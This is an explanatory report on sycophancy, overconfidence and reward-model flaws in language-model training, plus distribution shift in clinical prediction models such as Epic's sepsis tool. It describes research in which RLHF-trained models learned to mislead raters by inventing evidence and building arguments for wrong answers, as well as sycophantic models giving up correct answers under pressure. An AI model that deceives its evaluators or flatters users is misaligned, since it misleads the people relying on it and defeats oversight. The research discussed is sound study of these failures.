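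Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the analysed cases where a model abandoned it. Teaching these models more facts would probably not have helped much, because in most cases they still had the right fact available. Emotional appeals weakened a model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 20.0% for appeals to logic. Frightened patients and angry litigants are likely to make emotional appeals without intending them as a tactic.

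Tang and colleagues suggest that models resisted stereotypes better because developers train them to refuse such claims but not to defend ordinary facts against a persistent user. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the figures at five turns are more relevant to everyday advice. Even those figures come from a simulated user designed to be relentless. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed script, DeepSeek's collapse rate at five turns fell from 50% to 20%. Claude Sonnet 5 also graded the replies, including its own, but a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

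Smaller, cheaper models can be sycophantic even when no one argues with them. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports sycophantic reasoning rates of 60.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 25.7% for Gemini 3 Flash on single questions about pathology images. Here too, both models were less sycophantic on a test of social bias, with rates of 20.0% and 0.9% respectively.

Personal advice often has no agreed right answer, but researchers can compare a model's judgments with people's. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (What is AI sycophancy?), describes a study by Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues that appeared in *Science* in March 2026. People who read users' accounts of their own conduct judged the user to be in the right 39% of the time. The average rate for eleven AI models was 49 percentage points higher. In about 2,000 Reddit posts where most commenters had blamed the writer, the models' responses supported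 the writer 51% of the time. In an experiment with 2,405 participants, people trusted the sycophantic AI more and were keener to use it again. Training a model on those people's ratings or return visits would reinforce its sycophancy.

In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more), Gubailovsky reports that Stanford researchers followed known weaknesses of language models across successive releases. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references to research. But three weaknesses became worse, including sycophancy.

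### Approval without correctness

Sycophancy is easiest to recognise when the user has stated a view. A model could also learn to make its own mistakes look right, which would be harder for a rater to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary RLHF had this effect.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long story, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. For the story task, they trained one version with a reward model based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers, and another with a reward model based on judgements of the task itself. People evaluated the model's answers and programs from before and after RLHF. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

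| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of all verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Story questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | up 18.3 points |

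The answers were barely more correct than before training. In the story task, the trained models had learned to invent evidence, quote selectively and build consistent arguments for the wrong choice. The programs they wrote were harder to read and had fewer of the common faults people look for.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) that faults in the experiment caused much of this. They had planned to build on the study and noticed, while rerunning it, that their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They traced this to the code, which cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received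 no story at all, only the question, the two options and the argument. The language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could only make the arguments sound more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with general preferences. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but not why its accuracy fell in the original experiment.

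Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings. They did not retest the task-specific reward model, though it too had never received the story. For the programming task, they examined the code and found that it shortened about a third of the prompts and limited the length of the programs, but they did not repeat the training. They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody has checked whether people would still accept more wrong answers from a model trained on the full stories.

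Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that it had limited the information deliberately, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that Wen's paper never mentions the restriction. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, but they object to using the paper as evidence of how often ordinary training does so.

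The objection is convincing, and the paper's figures should not serve as estimates of the effects of ordinary RLHF. The flawed version still resembles some real rating work. A physician who compares two replies without seeing the patient, or a contractor who can't open the case that a legal answer cites, must also judge an argument without the facts that would settle it. The corrected run suggests that training improves accuracy when those facts are available to the model and to whatever scores it.

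### Overoptimisation

So far we have assumed that the reward model accurately copies the raters' preferences, including the bad ones. But it can stop matching them, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains how.

The raters compared answers that the fine-tuned model wrote before reinforcement learning, and the reward model learned to score answers like those. As training proceeds, the language model's answers resemble them less and less, and the scores become less accurate. The scores keep rising, but people would see no improvement in the answers, or even a decline. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation.

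It is a form of distribution shift in which training itself creates the unfamiliar cases. More comparisons of the old answers may not fix it. A reward model never copies human judgement perfectly, so even with unlimited data, training produces the version that best fits the old answers, and a different version would fit the new ones better. The penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the answers familiar, which limits the damage but also how much the model can improve.

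Developers can ask raters to compare the new answers, but this is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current model is likely to write. If each answer in a pair is now three times as probable as before, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 3 = 9. They then continue training with the new reward model and measure the penalty from the current model instead of the original.

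On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter model trained in the standard way beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, compared with 73.6% after two rounds of correction. A small chatbot improved less, from 66.1% to 69.5%. A larger reward model judged these comparisons instead of people, so the results show better agreement with that model, not with people. The new penalty may have contributed more than the reweighting. In a separate single run, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

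Overoptimisation and amplified bias need different remedies. Fresh ratings will reveal overoptimisation, because raters would dislike the new answers. They won't correct a bias towards sycophancy, because raters who like sycophantic answers will rate them highly again.

### How far verifiable rewards help

A verifiable reward removes the rater. A program compares the answer with a known result, so the model gets no reward for agreeing with a user's wrong guess. A developer could add wrong guesses to exam questions and reward only correct answers, which would train the model to resist them. Overoptimisation is also less of a danger, because an exact check works as well on unfamiliar answers as on familiar ones. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward still favours agreement, the check is badly specified.

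Checks are often incomplete, though, as in the programming task in the study by Wen and colleagues. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, but the training reward required a program to pass only the two simplest. The researchers chose this rule to imitate human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, the model's programs passed the easy tests and won more approval but were hardly more likely to pass all the tests. The reward had the same weakness as a hurried rater, even though it didn't include any rater's opinion. The shortened prompts may also have contributed to these results.

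The check may also cover only part of an answer. A reward for the right diagnosis does not depend on whether the explanation was sound or whether the reply mentioned the symptom that should send the patient to hospital. In medicine, the known result may itself be a doctor's opinion, and the program then reproduces any bias in that opinion.

Even for the tenant with the worn carpet, a program could confirm that the cited rule exists and the deadline is correct, but raters would still have to judge whether a firm letter is more likely to recover the deposit or provoke a dispute.

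## Why stated confidence drifts from accuracy

Advice that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if its user can tell which answers to double-check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. One gives low confidence to its mistakes, so a user can look those answers up, while the other's mistakes look just like its correct answers. Much of the training that makes language models more accurate leaves them overconfident, and some of it makes them more so.

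### Measuring the gap

Suppose a model answers ten questions and attaches a confidence to each answer.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

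The weighted average gap here is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25 percentage points. Real confidence scores vary more than this, so researchers usually sort answers into ten bands and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. The result depends on where they draw the bands, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify the choice.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

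Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. An answer given at 90% confidence adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. At 60% confidence, it adds 0.16 if correct and 0.36 if wrong. The ten answers add up to 3.05, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.305.

The model could bring its ECE to zero by stating 50% every time, since half its answers are right, but this would not help anyone decide which answers to check. If it instead stated 60% for the better group and 40% for the worse one, its ECE would still be zero, but its Brier score would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. Unlike ECE, the Brier score partly reflects how well the model tells good answers from bad ones.

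Another measure, AUROC, depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The ten answers score 0.60.

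### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model computes a probability for every possible token before choosing one. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can treat the probability of the letter B as the model's confidence in B. Someone using a chatbot normally sees only the reply, which may include a phrase like "I am 80% sure". The model generates that percentage as text, like the rest of the reply, and it may not match the model's internal probabilities. Either the stated percentage or the internal probabilities can be well calibrated when the other is not.

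Token probabilities are awkward to use with longer answers. If each token in a 20-token reply has a probability of 90%, the whole reply has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The figure is low largely because the same advice can be worded in many ways, so it is a poor guide to whether the advice is sound. One workaround, known as P(True), is to ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of the token "true".

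Pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated token probabilities, and Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain why in *Know When You're Wrong*. In next-word prediction, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. On average, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that in some context the next word is "benign" 70% of the time and "malignant" 30% of the time. If the model gives "benign" a probability of 70%, the average penalty is 0.61. If it gives 99%, the penalty is a little lower when "benign" comes next but so much higher when "malignant" does that the average rises to 1.39.

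### Before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, using multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The six were a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

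On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the models' usual chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. The effect varied widely between models. Instruction tuning alone raised ECE from 5.7 to 8.0 points in the larger Llama model and from 6.2 to 38.4 points in the smaller Gemma model.

The table gives the results for the larger Gemma model, which has 27 billion parameters. Its increase in ECE was close to the average.

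| | Base model | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| Brier score, token probabilities | 0.142 | 0.226 | 0.245 |
| ECE, token probabilities | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| ECE, P(True) | 4.3 | 24.0 | 31.8 |
| ECE, stated percentage | 52.1 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| ECE, stated level from "very low" to "very high" | 33.6 | 52.6 | 45.6 |

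These errors cover all four options, including the three wrong ones, so they are not comparable with figures for a model's chosen answer alone. For the last three rows, the researchers presented each option as the answer and asked how confident the model was in it. A model that replied "90%" every time would have an ECE of 65 points, since only a quarter of the options are right. The models were similarly overconfident. Their confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but when they judged the options as their own answers, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. The base model's stated percentages were also poor, so in this case instruction tuning made an existing fault worse.

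Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether an answer's apparent source affected the model's confidence by placing the same answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 points with stated percentages and 26.8 points with verbal levels. Sycophancy would instead produce more confidence in the user's answer. The researchers suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

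The researchers recommend asking a model for its confidence in an answer as if the user had proposed it, which lowered calibration error without retraining. Since these models were overconfident, almost anything that lowered their confidence would have reduced the error. In the researchers' plots, confidence in correct and incorrect answers mostly overlapped with or without this framing, so the method seems better at reducing overconfidence than at identifying wrong answers.

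### Reward models that favour high confidence

Part of the change may come from the reward model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and added a random confidence score to each answer. Given two copies of the same answer, reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with a confidence score from 7 to 10 than to the copy with a score from 0 to 3, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer in a pair had the high score and the better answer had the low one, the models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the scores.

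Training with such a reward model should push stated confidence up, just as a small preference for agreement grows into sycophancy. Leng and colleagues compared two pairs of public models before and after preference training. On common-sense questions, the models' stated confidence was spread over the scale before training and mostly near the top afterwards. The experiment does not show where the reward models' preference came from. Ordinary preference data rarely include numerical confidence scores, so the reward models may have generalised from raters' preference for confident prose, but nobody tested the raters for this.

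One of the paper's remedies retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse. In one test, on school mathematics problems, this lowered ECE by 6.4 points compared with standard training and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. The other remedy keeps the reward model and adjusts its score:

adjusted reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

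Here *r* is the answer's score without its stated confidence. If *r* is 1 above the running average, full confidence adds 1 to the reward and zero confidence subtracts 1. If *r* is 1 below average, the signs reverse. Neither remedy needs an answer key, so both work for open-ended advice, but both tie confidence to the ratings. If raters prefer a mistaken answer, the model will learn to give it with high confidence.

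Sycophancy does not necessarily make a model much more overconfident. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded a model for agreeing with wrong answers, and the model's expected calibration error rose by only 0.6 points, which could easily have been chance.

### Overconfidence without human raters

Verifiable rewards can also produce overconfidence. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's confidence. Suppose that, given what the model can work out, option A has a 60% chance of being right and option B has 40%. A calibrated model would give A a probability of 60%. If it picked its answers according to those probabilities, it would be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, but if it always picked A, it would be right 60% of the time. Training for correct answers therefore pushes the probability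 the model gives A towards 100%.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with verifiable rewards. Its average confidence on a hard mathematics competition rose from about 88% to above 98% during training, although it still got fewer than half the problems right.

Two other studies from 2026 compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples each for common-sense questions and for content moderation. Xie and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on seven tasks, using the same data for every method. The table shows how Yaldiz and colleagues' largest model did on common-sense questions, and Xie and colleagues' averages over all seven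 tasks.

| | Accuracy, Yaldiz and colleagues | ECE, Yaldiz and colleagues | Accuracy, Xie and colleagues | ECE, Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.5% | 16.8 | 78.2% | 16.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 6.0 | 82.0% | 3.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 14.8 | 80.6% | 13.5 |
| Direct preference optimisation | not tested | not tested | 81.3% | 11.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced ECE in both studies. Reinforcement learning reduced it slightly, even though the abstract by Xie and colleagues describes confidence as degraded. Both papers attribute the small improvement to higher accuracy. If a model's confidence stays at 98% while its accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, the gap shrinks by three points, but the confidence is no more informative. AUROC in the seven-task study supports this explanation, since it rose from 0.806 to only 0.809 after reinforcement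 learning, but to 0.879 after supervised fine-tuning. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mathematics, the ranking of right answers above wrong ones got worse as accuracy rose.

The starting models had already been through reinforcement learning or similar training, so these experiments measure the effect of more training on an overconfident model. Yaldiz and colleagues had each starting model answer every question 64 times, and in 95% to nearly 100% of the answers the probability of the final choice was above 99%. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of the answers a model already produces, so further training had very few answers expressing doubt to strengthen.

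The researchers also found out why the final choice looked so certain. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning for one question with reasoning from another that led to a different option, the model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 100%. The probability of the final choice therefore shows only how clearly the preceding text points to it, not how likely that text is to be right.

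These results seem to conflict with the damage from instruction tuning, which normally includes supervised fine-tuning. The difference probably comes from what the models imitated. Yaldiz and colleagues trained the model to output just the correct option, and Xie and colleagues included examples in which the model judged whether its own answer was correct. In data like these, an overconfident prediction is often wrong and incurs a large penalty. A physician's example reply to a patient contains no record of how often such replies are right, so fine-tuning on a thousand assured replies teaches a model to sound assured, however carefully the physicians wrote them.

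Confidence that clusters near 0% and 100% is also hard to use. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to only 31% with the original model, but from 2% to 84% with the fine-tuned model. With the fine-tuned model, a developer could therefore adjust the threshold to control how often the system looked up documents.

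### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also choose training methods by how well the resulting models do on tests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks encourage guessing, because "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with four options each, and both can work out 60 of the answers. One declines to answer the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about ten of them right and scores 70. The second model ranks higher, even though it gave 30 wrong answers and the first gave none. A developer who picks the version with the best score will pick the one that guesses.

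Kalai and colleagues propose that tests penalize a confident error more than saying "I don't know". If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points, and "I don't know" scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k* / (1 + *k*). With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 3 it is 75%. A test on drug doses could set a higher penalty than a test on film trivia.

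This argument about incentives does not measure how much of today's overconfidence comes from test scoring. It applies equally to verifiable rewards, which also give a lucky guess full marks.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If the reward ignores confidence, one obvious repair is to include it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *q* with its answer and subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

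reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows what happens when an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The ordinary reward would average 0.60 in every row, so it doesn't favor any stated confidence level over another. With the penalty, stating the true figure of 60% yields the highest average reward.

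The model earns the highest average reward by choosing the best answer it can find and stating its confidence accurately. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². For any given answer, this is highest when *q* equals *p*, which leaves *p*². Because *p*² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, the model can't do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would earn a reward of 0.

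Some calibration penalties make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, as in pretraining. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated at 60%, would then earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% would earn 0.

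Damani and colleagues tried their reward on a 7-billion-parameter base model. The training questions required facts from two paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one or both from many of the questions, leaving some without the necessary evidence. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
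|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Ordinary verifiable reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, confidence was still off by 21 points on average, less than half the error under the ordinary reward. Training a separate model to predict whether each answer was right achieved much of the gain without changing the reward. This reduced the calibration error to 7 points on familiar questions and 24 on unfamiliar ones, but it doubled the number of large models to train and run.

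*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also found that a Brier-type reward left a 3-billion-parameter model well calibrated. Rewards with weaker penalties for overconfidence generally produced more overconfident models. The one exception was a model that often failed to give its answer in the required format.

### Criticisms of the Brier reward

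Ma and colleagues argue that the Brier penalty makes models worse at reasoning. Their model solved 32.8% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition when trained with the penalty and 40.0% when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. According to their analysis, when a model is overconfident, training steps that improve accuracy tend to conflict with those that improve calibration. This is consistent with the formula above, which identifies the best final outcome but does not guarantee that training will reach it.

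The loss of accuracy was usually smaller than the competition result suggests. When both models had to state their confidence, average accuracy over five mathematics tests was 56.5% with the penalty and 57.4% without it. The ordinary model scored 60.4% when it didn't have to state its confidence, so most of the loss came with the instruction to do so. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports no loss after training a model of the same size and family, with average mathematics accuracy of 65.3% with the penalty and 64.2% with the ordinary reward.

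Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by splitting the reply in two. They reward the reasoning and answer for being correct, and separately reward the confidence statement for matching the results. Each reward affects only its own part of the text. Their model averaged 60.8% on the five tests. Its ECE was 12.8 points, compared with 13.9 for the Brier reward.

Wang, Luo and colleagues raise a different problem, which also affects the split reward. Before reinforcement learning, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, and wrong answers received about the same high confidence as right ones. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence figures that a model produces, so low ones are rarely rewarded. After training with the Brier penalty, the model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but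 its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To fix this, the researchers add a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model tries each question 50 times, and the researchers set a target confidence for each attempt halfway between the success rate on that question and the attempt's own result, counted as 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, the target is 80% for a correct attempt and 30% for a wrong one, so the average target across all 50 is the true rate of 60%. They then select equal numbers of attempts for each target value, so that the model sees plenty of low ones. Adding this step to the Brier reward cut ECE from 14.5 to 8.6 points in mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 points on eight general datasets.

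The Brier reward clearly helps. Wang, Luo and colleagues report that it did not improve the ranking of right over wrong answers as training went on, but in their final mathematics results the model trained with it had an AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.719 for the starting model. The errors of 18 to 31 points on general questions are the more serious limitation, because the public will often ask a model questions unlike those it was trained on.

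All these repairs except those of Leng and colleagues also need questions with known answers, so, like verifiable rewards, they are of little use for advice that nobody can check.

### Current frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which researchers can retrain and inspect. The makers of larger commercial models have published little evidence on whether the same is true of theirs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every report gave results on dozens of tests, but none gave a calibration figure. They meant the review as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI described how RLHF affected calibration in its GPT-4 report, but dropped the practice in later releases.

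One finding does carry over to at least one commercial model, GPT-5.2. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated their test of whether confidence depends on who gave the answer, the model was again more confident in answers presented as its own. The difference was 7.6 points with P(True), 11.2 points with stated percentages and 22.2 points with verbal levels.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) compared the stated confidence of six models. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered an exam question about happiness, and each model had to match the answers to the students and state its confidence. Random matching would be right a third of the time.

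| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The least accurate models were among the most confident, while Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 27 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost equalled its accuracy, but that match could be a coincidence. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or higher for wrong answers.

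This is weak evidence about the models in general. Lee used only three texts and picked them because they defied stereotypes, with the youngest student writing most formally. Repeating the task hundreds of times measures each model's behaviour on those texts precisely, but it doesn't show how the model behaves on others. The results do show that overconfidence is not universal among recent models, and that a figure for one model does not reliably predict the figure for another.

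A reward that ignores confidence gives models of any size the same incentive to be overconfident. But commercial developers may have added calibration rewards or other corrections that they have not described. A hospital or law firm would have to test a model on questions from its own work, with known answers, before relying on the model's stated confidence.

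## What happens when cases differ from the training data

Testing a model on a hospital's patients shows how it performs on those patients. It may perform differently on next year's patients, who may have a new virus, or at another hospital, which may treat more people with cancer. The remedy for such differences, called distribution shift, depends on what has changed.

### Four kinds of change

A model may receive different kinds of cases from those it was trained on. A model trained on data from adults may be used for children, or a chatbot trained on tidy exam questions may receive a rambling message full of typos. The same signs may still indicate the same illness, but the training data included few cases like these. Developers can detect this change without waiting for outcomes by comparing new inputs with the training inputs.

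The outcome can be rarer or more common than it was in the training data. For example, a specialist clinic sees far more of a disease than a family doctor does, because other doctors refer likely cases there.

The link between signs and outcome can also change. Suppose doctors at one hospital order antibiotics only when they suspect a serious infection, and 30% of the patients who get them have sepsis. Surgeons at a second hospital give antibiotics routinely before operations, so only 3% of the patients who get them have sepsis. Two patients with identical records, one at each hospital, then have very different risks. No amount of data from the first hospital would reveal this difference, and the second hospital can discover it only by recording outcomes.

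Finally, facts change. When a state moves its voter registration deadline, the old answer to the same question becomes wrong, and someone has to replace the old date wherever the system might find it.

Several of these changes often happen at once. Training can also cause a shift, as when a language model's answers become less like those its reward model learned to score.

### When an illness becomes rarer

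Suppose a test flags 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in two clinics.

| | One patient in five is ill | One patient in fifty is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 20 |
| Ill patients the test flags | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy patients the test flags | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 16% |
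| Share of all-clears that are right | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Share of all results that are right | 90% | 90% |

Overall accuracy is the same in both clinics, but in the second, most alarms are false and all-clears are slightly more likely to be correct.

A short formula gives the same result:

odds that an alarm is right = odds of illness × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The last part is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. In the first clinic, the odds of illness are 200 to 800, or 0.25, so the odds that an alarm is right are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. In the second, the odds of illness are 20 to 980, or about 0.02, so the odds that an alarm is right are about 0.18, a probability of 16%.

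If only the rate of illness has changed, the developer can easily correct the stated risks by converting each one to odds and multiplying it by the ratio of the new odds of illness to the old, about 0.08 here. A stated risk of 69% then becomes 16%. The corrected risk is accurate, but the test still flags 98 healthy people. The clinic can reduce that number by raising the threshold for an alarm, but it will then miss more ill patients.

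The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%. They often don't, because a clinic where a disease is less common may also see it at an earlier stage, when the signs are fainter.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes this version as a regression with static coefficients, so it gave each sign the same weight in every hospital.

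Hundreds of American hospitals had Epic's sepsis model when researchers at the University of Michigan published its best-known external validation in 2021. They measured how well the model's scores ranked patients and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of hospital stays but still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

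Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis on its own terms but objects to its use of billing codes to identify sepsis, calling this imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

The model's performance also depended on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of this version with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Patients with cancer or several conditions often have abnormal readings for other reasons, which probably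 makes sepsis harder to detect.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, and each health system can retrain it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems that had all retrained it locally. They set the alert threshold separately in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

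| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length of stay, days | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis whom it flags | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Two of the changes had opposite effects at MetroHealth. Its model raised the fewest false alarms, about 40 per 1,000 patients compared with about 160 at Michigan, but sepsis was so rare there that four in five alarms were still false. With the same sensitivity and specificity at Oregon's sepsis rate, about half of the alarms would have been correct.

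A change in prevalence alone does not change AUROC, so the differences in AUROC must have another cause. Emory and MetroHealth had many short visits, and people who go home after a few hours are probably easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. The thresholds also varied widely. Michigan used 14 and would have caught fewer cases at MetroHealth's threshold of 35.

On the same patients, the first version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alarms were right. The second version did better in all four systems. Epic's own tests had given AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and the second version was just below that range in one system, within it in another and above it in the other two. It is unclear how much of the gain came from local retraining, because Epic changed the algorithm at the same time. Epic also trained the second version on the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues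 used to judge both versions, which favours the second.

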